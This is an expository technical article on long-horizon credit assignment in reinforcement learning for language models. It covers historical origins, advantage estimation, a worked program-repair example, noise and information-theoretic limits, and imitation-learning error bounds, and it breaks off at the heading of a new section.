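# Credit assignment over long horizons in reinforcement learning for language models

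## What the credit-assignment problem is

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, making actions that lead to good scores more likely. The credit-assignment problem is working out which actions contributed to the score when a task takes many actions and the score arrives only at the end. A chess player faces this problem after losing a forty-move game, when a single blunder may have decided the result. Developers of large language models face it when they train a model on long tasks such as repairing software, where the model may write thousands of words or issue dozens of commands before anything checks the result.

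### Origins

Marvin Minsky described the problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). A game of chess ends in a clear win or loss, but the result depends on a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky supposed there were a million and asked whether each could receive a millionth of the credit. He thought this worked only where the rewarded parts were nearly independent, and that this independence made such machines weak problem-solvers.

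Minsky's cautionary example was a program-writing machine by R. M. Friedberg. A generator produced random programs of 64 instructions for a simulated computer. Whenever a program did its small task correctly, every instruction in it became more likely to appear again in the same place. The machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but it took about a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. Minsky thought that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, so rewarding each instruction separately teaches the machine very little.

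Like Friedberg's scheme, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models, spreads one end-of-attempt score evenly over everything the model wrote. It works far better than Friedberg's machine did. One large difference is that Friedberg's generator began with random instructions, while a language model already has much of the skill when reinforcement learning begins.

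Richard Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), studied the timing side of the problem. One system he explored balanced a pole on a moving cart, and its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of its track. One part of the system learned how to push the cart. A second part learned from the failures to estimate how well the system was doing at each moment, so the system could credit or blame a push long before the pole fell. This second part is an ancestor of today's critics, which are learned models that predict the final reward from a point partway through a task. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) set out the general idea of assigning credit by the change from one prediction to the next, instead of waiting to compare each prediction with the final outcome.

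Temporal credit assignment differs from structural credit assignment, which is the problem of determining which internal parts of a system deserve credit for a given action. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* treats the two as related problems. In a neural network, backpropagation handles the structural problem by computing how each parameter affected the output. The temporal problem disappears when a teacher gives feedback on every action, as the University of Wisconsin's undated page *Reinforcement Learning* points out about supervised learning. It arises again when the only feedback is a single number for a whole sequence.

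### The model as a policy, and what counts as an action

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and the software draws one token from that distribution. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a rule $\pi(a \mid s)$ that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation, or state, $s$. An attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final result, is a *trajectory* $\tau$.

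The unit of action does not have to be the token. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods for language models, sets out a nested hierarchy in which an attempt contains turns, a turn contains segments such as reasoning steps, and a segment contains tokens. A turn is one model response together with what the environment sends back, such as the contents of a file the model asked to read. The choice of unit greatly changes the *horizon*, which is the number of actions between the start of a task and its outcome. Zhang cites one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. The horizon in that set-up is about 64 if each turn counts as an action and many thousands if each token does.

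The simplest formal picture treats the entire response as a single action. The prompt $x$ is the state, the response $y$ is the action, a reward $R(x, y)$ comes back, and the episode is over. A problem of this one-step shape is a *bandit*, after the slot machine, where each pull pays out or doesn't and has no effect on the next. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big]$$

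According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), developers who train a model on human preferences usually treat the whole response as a single action, because the score is given to the whole response. With only one action, there is no credit to divide, so the credit-assignment problem seems not to arise.

The many-step picture is the *Markov decision process*, or decision process for short. In state $s_t$ the policy picks an action $a_t$, the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and this repeats for $T$ steps. The probability of a whole trajectory is the chance of its starting state, multiplied at every step by the probability of the action and by that of the state it leads to:

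$$P(\tau) = P(s_0)\;\times\;\underbrace{\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\,p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)}_{\text{first step}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\,p(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)}_{\text{second step}}\;\times\;\cdots$$

If each token is an action, the transition is trivial, because the new state is the old text plus that token. Transitions can be unpredictable when each turn is an action, since a command may time out or a web page may have changed. The model's input also covers only part of the environment's true state, which makes this harder version a *partially observed* decision process.

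Both pictures can describe the very same training run. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and a procedure that makes the response as a unit more likely pushes up every term in that sum with the same weight. The bandit picture therefore doesn't remove the division of credit. It fixes the division in advance, at equal credit for every token.

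The general form of the update makes the point visible. Policy-gradient methods, the family to which GRPO belongs, change the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a_t$ more likely. The number $\Psi_t$ is the credit given to that action. A positive value makes the action more likely, a negative value makes it less likely, and zero leaves its probability unchanged. Lambert lists six standard choices for $\Psi_t$, including the total reward of the trajectory, which is the same for every action, and the advantage, which is specific to each action.

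### Value and advantage

The *value* of a state is the final reward one should expect from there if the current policy carries on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(\tau) \mid s\big]$$

If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, value is simply the probability of success from that point. (Textbook definitions add a discount factor, which makes distant rewards count for less. Training on human preferences almost always sets it to 1, which switches it off.) The *action value* $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the same expectation after the policy has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and the *advantage* is the difference between the two:

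$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$$

So the advantage is how much an action raises or lowers the expected final reward compared with the policy's average action at that point. Where actions have predictable effects it takes an even simpler form. With $r_t$ for any reward that arrives at step $t$,

$$A^\pi(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$$

With a single reward at the end, $r_t$ is zero until the last step, and each earlier action's advantage is the change in the chance of success after that action. If the environment is partly random, this change also depends on how the environment happens to respond, so the advantage is the average change over its possible responses.

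*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers broadly agree on the informal idea of credit but have no agreed formula for it. The survey deliberately defines credit loosely, as the output of some function $K(c, a, g)$ that takes a context, an action and a goal and returns the action's influence on reaching the goal. The credit-assignment problem is to approximate that function from a finite amount of experience. The survey tabulates nine candidates for $K$, including the advantage, and describes a trade-off between them. A truly causal measure would hold up when circumstances change but is very hard to learn from data, while plain action values are easier to learn but more brittle.

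In an example from their survey, an agent makes several choices in a row, but only the first determines whether it gets the reward. After a good first choice, every later action has an action value of 1, even though any alternative would have done as well. The advantage of each later action is 0, which correctly reflects that the action made no difference to the outcome.

An action's advantage depends on what the policy already does. If the reward is impossible without a particular first choice, but the policy always makes that choice, then the choice is no better than the policy's average and its advantage is 0. The advantage indicates whether the model should do something more often than it does now. That is usually what training needs, but it can be misleading as an explanation of why an attempt succeeded.

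### A worked example: repairing a program

Suppose an agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools, has to repair a bug. Tests at the end give a reward of 1 if the repair works and 0 if it doesn't. The model currently succeeds in half its attempts, so the value at the start is 0.5. Half the time it opens the right file first, and its chance of success rises to 0.8. Otherwise it opens a wrong one and the chance drops to 0.2.

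In one successful run, the agent opens the right file, searches the code for something it has already found, and then writes the correct patch. In a failed run, it opens the right file and writes a bad patch. The table compares each action's advantage with its *trajectory-level credit*, which is derived from the final reward and is the same for every action in a run. Here that credit is the final reward minus a *baseline* of 0.5, the model's average score on this task.

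| Run | Action | Chance of success before | Chance after | Advantage | Trajectory-level credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | Open the right file | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Successful | Redundant search | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Successful | Correct patch | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Failed | Open the right file | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Failed | Bad patch | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

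The advantages add up to +0.5 in the successful run and −0.5 in the failed run. Each advantage is a change in value, so the intermediate values cancel in the sum, leaving the final reward minus the starting value. Trajectory-level credit assigns this whole total to every action. The useless search is then reinforced as much as the patch that fixed the bug, and the failed run discourages the agent from opening the file it needed. Zhang describes a larger case, in which one wrong tool call at turn 3 brings the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it.

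These errors in individual runs cancel over many attempts. Of the attempts that open the right file, four in five succeed, so the average credit for opening it is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3, which equals its advantage. The redundant search also averages +0.3, but so does going straight to the patch, so the model gains no net preference for searching. Trajectory-level credit is therefore right on average, but it takes many attempts for that average to emerge from the noise.

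### Exploration, sparse reward, compounding error and memory

Several other difficulties also make long tasks hard to learn, and people often put them under the same heading. They need different remedies.

Tavakoli distinguishes exploration, which is discovering useful experiences, from credit assignment, which is making use of them once they exist. Suppose the bug is in a file that the model never opens, and all 64 attempts fail. Every attempt scores 0, so the average is 0, and each action gets 0 credit however the credit is divided, because there is no success to learn from.

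Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which the agent has to pick up a key and later use it to open a door with a reward behind it. The agent first gets through the door by luck. After that, progress depends on whether the training procedure can identify from the lucky run that the key mattered. They suggest that once the collected attempts include enough successes, any further failure is due to credit assignment. They leave open how many successes are enough, which makes this test less useful in practice. The two problems can also make each other worse. In the failed repair above, trajectory-level credit made the agent less likely to open the right file, so bad credit from one attempt can narrow what later attempts explore.

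Sparse reward and long-horizon credit assignment are different problems, and either can occur without the other. If a model gets one guess at a four-digit code that opens a lock, only one answer in 10,000 is rewarded, but when a guess succeeds, it is clear which action deserves the credit. If an agent builds a web application over 50 turns, with a test score after every turn, and chooses an unsuitable database at turn 2, rewards are frequent, but the cause of a low score can be dozens of turns earlier.

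Pignatelli and colleagues complain that the literature often runs sparse and delayed rewards together. In their terms, reward is delayed when actions do affect the outcome but the effect shows late, and sparse when most actions hardly affect the outcome at all. They call a task $\varepsilon$-information-sparse if

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Z \mid s, a)\,\|\,P(Z \mid s)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

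where $Z$ is the total reward from that point on and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far two probability distributions differ. In words, even under the most informative policy, learning which action the agent took barely changes the forecast of its reward. The program repair is not sparse in this sense, since choosing the file and writing the patch both shift the odds a good deal. Its reward is only late.

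**Compounding error** is a separate problem from credit assignment, because errors accumulate while the model acts, even after training has ended. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, with no chance to recover from a mistake, completes 100 steps without one only about 37 per cent of the time. That figure is pessimistic for an agent that runs tests and fixes what it broke. Perfect credit doesn't prevent compounding error. A model trained on transcripts of expert programmers, with a correct label for every action, can still make a small mistake that leaves it with a half-edited file that no longer compiles. Because that situation never came up in the transcripts, the model performs worse there, and another mistake becomes more likely. Credit assignment becomes relevant only when someone wants to train on the failed run and has to find the mistake that caused the failure.

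Credit assignment works backward from an outcome to past actions, and is a separate problem from memory, which carries past information forward to the present action. Either can fail without the other. For example, an agent reads a note at turn 3 saying that a function must return its result in seconds. By turn 60, the software around the model has cut the early turns to save space, and the agent writes a patch that returns milliseconds. The training procedure might correctly identify the patch as the action that caused the failure, but that wouldn't help, because the model's input at turn 60 no longer contained the fact it needed. Conversely, a model with its entire history in view may still have been trained with credit badly divided among its actions.

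Information missing from the trainer's record can also damage credit assignment. Zhang proves this with a small construction in which a hidden setting, on or off with equal probability, determines which of two commands the agent issues, and every recorded attempt succeeds. The log is consistent with a world in which the first command always works and the second would have failed half the time, but it is equally consistent with the reverse. The first command deserves credit in one case and blame in the other, and no method can distinguish the two cases from the logged text, actions and rewards alone. To find out, the trainer would have to restore the exact state from before the command, including the hidden setting, run each command from there, and compare the results.

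## Why longer tasks make credit harder to assign

In the program-repair example, giving every action the final score was misleading in any single run but correct on average. The average is correct for every policy and every task length. Longer tasks add noise, which is random error that only averaging over many attempts can remove. How fast the noise grows depends on how many of the actions matter and how predictable the others are.

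### The final reward is correct credit on average

Training tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, which is the reward of each possible trajectory weighted by its probability under the policy. The trainer needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(\tau)$$

Nobody can sum over every possible trajectory. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard way round this, which uses the identity $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$. It turns the sum into an average over attempts that the model actually makes. The logarithm also turns the trajectory's probability from a product into a sum, in which only the terms for the policy's choices depend on $\theta$. The other terms vanish:

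$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Every action here receives the whole final reward. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from that reward doesn't change the average because, in any state, the gradient terms cancel over the policy's own choices:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

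Probabilities have to add up to 1, so the policy can't make every action more likely at once. Adding the same number to the return for every action therefore doesn't change the expected policy gradient.

The same fact connects the final reward to the advantage. Take one state and one action, and average the final reward over everything that might happen afterwards. By definition the result is the action value $Q^\pi(s_t, a_t)$. The value $V^\pi(s_t)$ depends only on the state, so subtracting it changes nothing on average, and the difference between the two is the advantage:

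$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(\tau) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A^\pi(s_t, a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

The left side is trajectory-level credit and the right side is exact credit. Both give the same average parameter update, whether the attempt has three actions or three thousand. The other actions in an attempt also affect its reward, but they only add random variation to the trajectory-level credit for action $a_t$.

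Practical formulas introduce small biases. GRPO's baseline is the mean score of a group that includes the attempt itself. On its own, this multiplies the average update by $1 - 1/G$ for a group of $G$ attempts, without changing its direction. GRPO also divides each attempt's update by the attempt's length. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this biases the estimate, so that updates shrink as responses get longer. These biases come from the particular formulas, not from sharing one reward among all the actions.

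### A coin-flip example

A small example shows how large the noise can be. Suppose an attempt consists of $T$ decisions, and the policy makes each one by flipping a fair coin between A and B. The reward is 1 if one particular decision is A, and 0 if it is B. The other $T - 1$ decisions don't affect the reward, but the trainer doesn't know that.

Each decision has its own parameter, the log-odds of choosing A. When the policy is equally likely to pick A or B, the gradient term $\nabla \log \pi$ is $+\tfrac12$ if it picks A and $-\tfrac12$ if it picks B. The baseline is the average reward, $\tfrac12$, so the credit is $+\tfrac12$ after a success and $-\tfrac12$ after a failure. Each parameter's update is the gradient term times the credit.

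If the decisive flip comes out A, the attempt succeeds and the flip's update is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = +\tfrac14$. If it comes out B, the attempt fails and the update is $(-\tfrac12) \times (-\tfrac12)$, which is also $+\tfrac14$. So every attempt pushes the decisive parameter towards A by the same amount. The other flips don't affect the result, so each of their updates is $+\tfrac14$ or $-\tfrac14$ at random. These updates average to zero, which is the credit those flips should get.

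Now compare the sizes. The useful part of the update has length $\tfrac14$. The random part has $T - 1$ components of size $\tfrac14$, and after averaging over $N$ attempts its typical length is $\tfrac14\sqrt{(T-1)/N}$. The ratio is

$$\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{signal}} = \sqrt{\frac{T-1}{N}}$$

With $T = 100$ decisions and a single attempt, the random part is about ten times as long as the useful part. The two become equal only when the number of attempts, $N$, reaches $T - 1$, or 99. Each attempt also takes more computation as $T$ grows, so the total computation needed to reach that point grows roughly with the square of the length, from 9,900 decisions for $T = 100$ to 39,800 for $T = 200$.

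Exact advantages would remove the noise. The decisive choice has an advantage of $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ and every other choice has 0, so the first attempt gives the right update, however large $T$ is.

### Why this is not a general law

In this example, each decision has its own parameter, so the random pushes affect only decisions that don't matter, and the policy learns the decisive choice just as quickly at $T = 1{,}000$ as at $T = 10$. The noise does harm when decisions share parameters, as they do in a neural network. In the extreme case where all 100 decisions share one parameter, the pushes add up, and a single attempt moves the parameter the right way 50% of the time, the wrong way 42%, and not at all 8%. Real networks lie somewhere between these extremes, and the length of the task alone doesn't determine where.

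Treating each token as a fair coin flip overstates the noise, because a language model is nearly certain of most of its tokens. A token chosen with 99% probability adds about a twenty-fifth as much noise as a fair coin flip. This is partly why trajectory-level credit can work at all on responses of 10,000 tokens.

*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the usual claim that variance, the square of the typical error, grows in proportion to the horizon. The final reward must be only weakly correlated with any one action's gradient term, and the terms at different turns must be roughly uncorrelated and similar in size. He et al. tested this growth by having Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, write 128 responses to one mathematics question. They computed the update from each response and measured its distance from the average update. In the part of the network they examined, the squared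 distance rose roughly in proportion to the response's length. This supports the linear rule for noise, at least within one question, but the test did not measure signal, and He et al. note that long responses sometimes carry more to learn from.

A better predictor than length is the share of actions that matter. Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, call a turn *routine* if every action the policy might take there leads to the same distribution of final rewards, and *critical* otherwise. For a coding agent, choosing which file to patch is usually critical. Whether it then runs the whole test suite or only the failing test is usually routine. The *decision density* $\rho$ is the expected number of critical turns divided by the total number of turns. Pernot and Retault prove that, with a perfect critic and some further conditions, turn-level credit beats trajectory-level credit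 by a factor that scales as

$$\frac{\text{signal-to-noise, turn-level}}{\text{signal-to-noise, trajectory-level}} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}$$

If a task with four critical turns grows from 16 turns to 100 by the addition of routine turns, the advantage of turn-level credit over trajectory-level credit grows by a factor of 2.5. If every added turn is critical, the theorem predicts no such growth, and trajectory-level credit can stay competitive without a critic.

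Pernot and Retault tested the formula in an artificial environment where they could set the density exactly, and the formula explained 99.9% of the variation over a fifty-fold range. They built that environment to satisfy their assumptions, so the result confirms the algebra more than it shows that the formula describes real agents. They also treat the formula as an upper limit, because the advantage is smaller when the policy is nearly deterministic on routine turns, and a critic loses much of its benefit when its errors are large compared with the decision density.

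Zhang's survey is inconsistent about how much longer tasks weaken the learning signal. An early section argues that total variance grows with the number of turns, so a pass-or-fail result after 100 turns leaves each action with about a hundredth of the signal-to-noise ratio it would have in a single-turn task. A later section states that no "universal horizon-only multiplier" exists, because the variance also depends on the baseline, on how the gradient terms vary together and on which trajectories the policy produces. The later section is correct. In the coin-flip example, the ratio falls by a factor of about 100 if it compares squared sizes but only about 10 if it compares the sizes themselves, and both factors change if the assumptions change.

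Zhang also suggests that trajectory-level credit works reasonably well on single-response reasoning because few of the tokens are critical decisions. In Pernot and Retault's analysis, however, trajectory-level credit does worst when only a few of many decisions are critical. A more convincing explanation for why it works reasonably well on single responses is that most tokens are predictable.

*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) attributes instability in training agents to noisy gradients, and argues that the variance of the final reward after a given action can grow exponentially with the horizon. This can't happen with a pass-or-fail reward, because the variance of a number that is always 0 or 1 never exceeds ¼. But the success rate can fall exponentially with the horizon. *h1* (2025) analyses tasks in which every step of a chain has to be right, and finds that the signal-to-noise ratio for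 one step is proportional to the number of attempts times the chance of completing the whole chain. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a 100-step chain in 0.6% of attempts, and the signal matches the noise after about 170 attempts. At 90% per step, it takes about 38,000. The cause here is the rarity of successes rather than dilution, since no step in such a chain is routine.

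Noise can make training collapse as well as slow it down. In experiments reported in *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026), high gradient variance preceded a sudden surge in the size of the updates, and training then collapsed. Discounting distant rewards reduces the noise but introduces some bias. Noise remains a concern because nearly all current methods for language models still work from the complete final reward, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

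### How long attempts are

Attempts range from a paragraph to the length of several novels. The first three columns of the table below show typical figures collected by Zhang. The last column shows the most information a pass-or-fail result can provide per million tokens, a limit the next part explains.

| Task | Turns | Tokens per attempt | Most bits per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 | 5,000 down to 1,250 |
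| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 | 1,000 down to 200 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more | 100 down to 33 or fewer |
| Simulated households and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 | 200 down to 33 |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 | 33 down to 10 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more | 10 down to 2 or fewer |
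| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 | 5 down to 1 |

These lengths depend on the model as well as the task. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000.

### At most one bit per attempt

A second argument about length concerns information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether an attempt passed supplies on average

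$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, uses this formula in *bits per sample*. It peaks at 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1% it gives about 0.08 bits, since failure is then no surprise. The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula, so an attempt of 500,000 tokens is worth no more than one of 500.

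Patel adds that low success rates also create noise. At a 1% success rate, a batch of 64 attempts contains no successes about half the time, and otherwise one or two lucky attempts dominate the update.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information reinforcement learning and pre-training supply per token. Ord estimates that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, supplies about 3 bits per token for most of its course. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems that take 10,000 tokens supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a skilled person an hour or two, Ord guesses that each attempt takes a million tokens, which lowers the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token.

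Ord grants that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. He also grants that scores for partial success could raise them, and that a bit of information about success at a task may be more valuable than a bit about the wording of a web comment. He hypothesizes that models will keep improving at the tasks they train on but gain less in breadth, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that pre-training brought.

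*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses the same arithmetic to predict that if reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a very small set of trainable parameters should be able to hold all of it. It tests this with LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. One run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, so it could supply at most 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on for the 8-billion-parameter model had about 3 million parameters, and training it worked as well as training the entire model.

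In an October 2025 interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put his complaint about reinforcement learning partly in terms of bits, but it is really about noise. He described the method as "sucking supervision through a straw" because the model may work for minutes before the trainer applies one number to everything it wrote. If the model tried several wrong approaches before reaching the right answer, training reinforces those too. Karpathy said a person would review the solution and work out which parts went well.

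Karpathy is right about a single attempt. But over many attempts, a wrong alley that lowers the chance of success turns up more often in failures, so its average credit is negative. His objection is therefore about how much sampling it takes to reach that average. He also thought everything before reinforcement learning was much worse.

### Why a few bits can be enough

These figures seem inconsistent with how well reinforcement learning works. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that its author calls speculative, points out that training can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps. It suggests that the bits from pre-training go toward predicting every token, and most have little to do with any given task, while the bits from a task's reward all concern success at that task. A pretrained model already has most of the skill and needs only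 a small, targeted change. A system that starts from nothing has to learn everything from the reward, which would explain why agents that learned Atari games from scratch needed so much play.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that the change can be small, in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze a 7.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and used GRPO to train just 13 numbers, which steer the model along fixed random directions. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%, so training just 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of that gain.

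Morris and colleagues' headline result, 91% on GSM8K, is harder to interpret because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in the text but 88.2% in a table. The higher baseline would leave a gain of only about three points. They also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Even so, the six-benchmark result is hard to explain unless the model could already do most of the mathematics.

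This reply applies only where the model already succeeds fairly often. Patel notes that if pre-training hasn't raised the success rate well above 1%, attempts provide hardly any bits of information. The reply also explains only why a small change is enough, and training still has to find that change. In the GSM8K experiment, the 13 numbers took up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, yet training used 90,000 attempts (7,500 problems, four attempts at each, and three passes through the data), so the limit of one bit per attempt can hardly have been the obstacle there.

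In the coin-flip example, averaging the updates can waste information. Suppose the trainer knew that exactly one of the 100 decisions determined the result, and looked for the decision that matched the result in every attempt. Each irrelevant decision has a 50% chance of matching in any one attempt, so the expected number that match in all of the first ten is 99/1,024, or about 0.1. Ten attempts would therefore usually be enough to identify the decisive choice, whereas averaging takes 99 attempts just to reduce the noise to the size of the signal.

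## Supervised fine-tuning and imitation of successful attempts

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example responses, which usually come from people or from a stronger model. It uses no reward at the end of an attempt, so it seems to avoid the noise that comes from sharing one reward among many actions. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y^*$ of $T$ tokens, the trainer minimises the loss

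$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

In supervised fine-tuning, every position has its own target, the token that the demonstrator wrote there. A position adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave that token a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. The update raises the target token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. Each position gets this correction whether or not the task succeeded, so there is no delayed reward to divide among the tokens.

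*GFT* (2026) rewrites the same update as a policy gradient. The reward is 1 if a sampled response matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, and the formula divides by the response's probability so that rare matches count for more:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

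*GFT* describes supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with an extremely sparse reward and high variance. This overstates the difficulty, because the trainer already has the demonstration and never has to sample until a match turns up. But the formula does show that every token of the demonstration gets full credit, whether or not it helped. Supervised fine-tuning therefore avoids the credit-assignment problem only if the demonstrator has already solved it by choosing well at each step. If a programmer's transcript includes a redundant search, the model learns to search redundantly. A model that imitates perfectly does exactly as well as its demonstrator.

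### Compounding error

The damage from compounding error, in which a model's mistakes lead it into situations the demonstrator never met, can grow with the square of the horizon, as Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem. Each of $T$ steps costs between 0 and 1, and the learner $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert visits. Then the total cost $C$ satisfies

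$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The first mistake can come at any of $T$ steps, and in the worst case every later step also fails. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 10 extra failed steps for a task of 100 steps and 40 for a task of 200. Errors do compound this badly in some tasks, so improving the bound requires further assumptions.

One such assumption is that mistakes are recoverable. Suppose a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, and $\varepsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the situations that the *learner* visits. The extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, which grows only linearly in $T$ if $u$ stays fixed. Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm trains the learner on these situations. It lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data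 and trains again. The expert must be available throughout training.

The quadratic bound also assumes that costs add up over the steps. A task with a single pass-or-fail result can fail only once, so imitation lowers the success rate by at most $T\varepsilon$. For 100 steps with an error rate of 0.1% per step, that is at most 10 percentage points.

### When the horizon drops out

Even this linear growth can disappear. Ross and Bagnell took the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how well a learner does after training on $n$ complete demonstrations with the loss above. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the learner $\hat\pi$ satisfies

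$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is expected reward, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can represent. The horizon does not appear in the expression.

The proof compares whole trajectories. The learner and the expert pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so the probability that the learner ever departs from the expert is the same on the learner's runs as on the expert's runs, which make up the training data. The loss is summed over all the steps of a demonstration, so training penalises a disagreement at any step. After a disagreement, the learner can lose at most $R$, however many steps remain.

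The result depends on three conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy. If the best policy it can represent still errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, a term proportional to $RT\varepsilon$ can return. A small model that imitates a much larger one may be in this position.
- The total reward must stay bounded as the task gets longer, as it does with a pass-or-fail result. If every step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed grows linearly with the horizon, or quadratically in the worst case if the expert's choices are partly random.
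- The set of policies under consideration must not have to grow with the horizon. Using the same parameters at every step helps, and language models do this, but a longer task may still call for a more complicated policy.

A language model acting as the expert usually samples its actions at random. For a pass-or-fail task, the bound then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, but it still doesn't contain the horizon.

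Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training imitators on tasks of different lengths. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, imitators fell no further behind the expert as the task grew from 50 to 500 steps. In a third task, a small transformer had to close open brackets in the right order. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the transformer fell further behind the expert as the sequences got longer. They attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex, and the size of the expert network's weights also grew with length.

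Longer tasks for language-model agents are usually also harder, so they probably resemble the brackets example more than the walking example. In software repair, *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.95 between the number of turns in an attempt and the success rate, although some attempts also run long because the agent is stuck.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own successes

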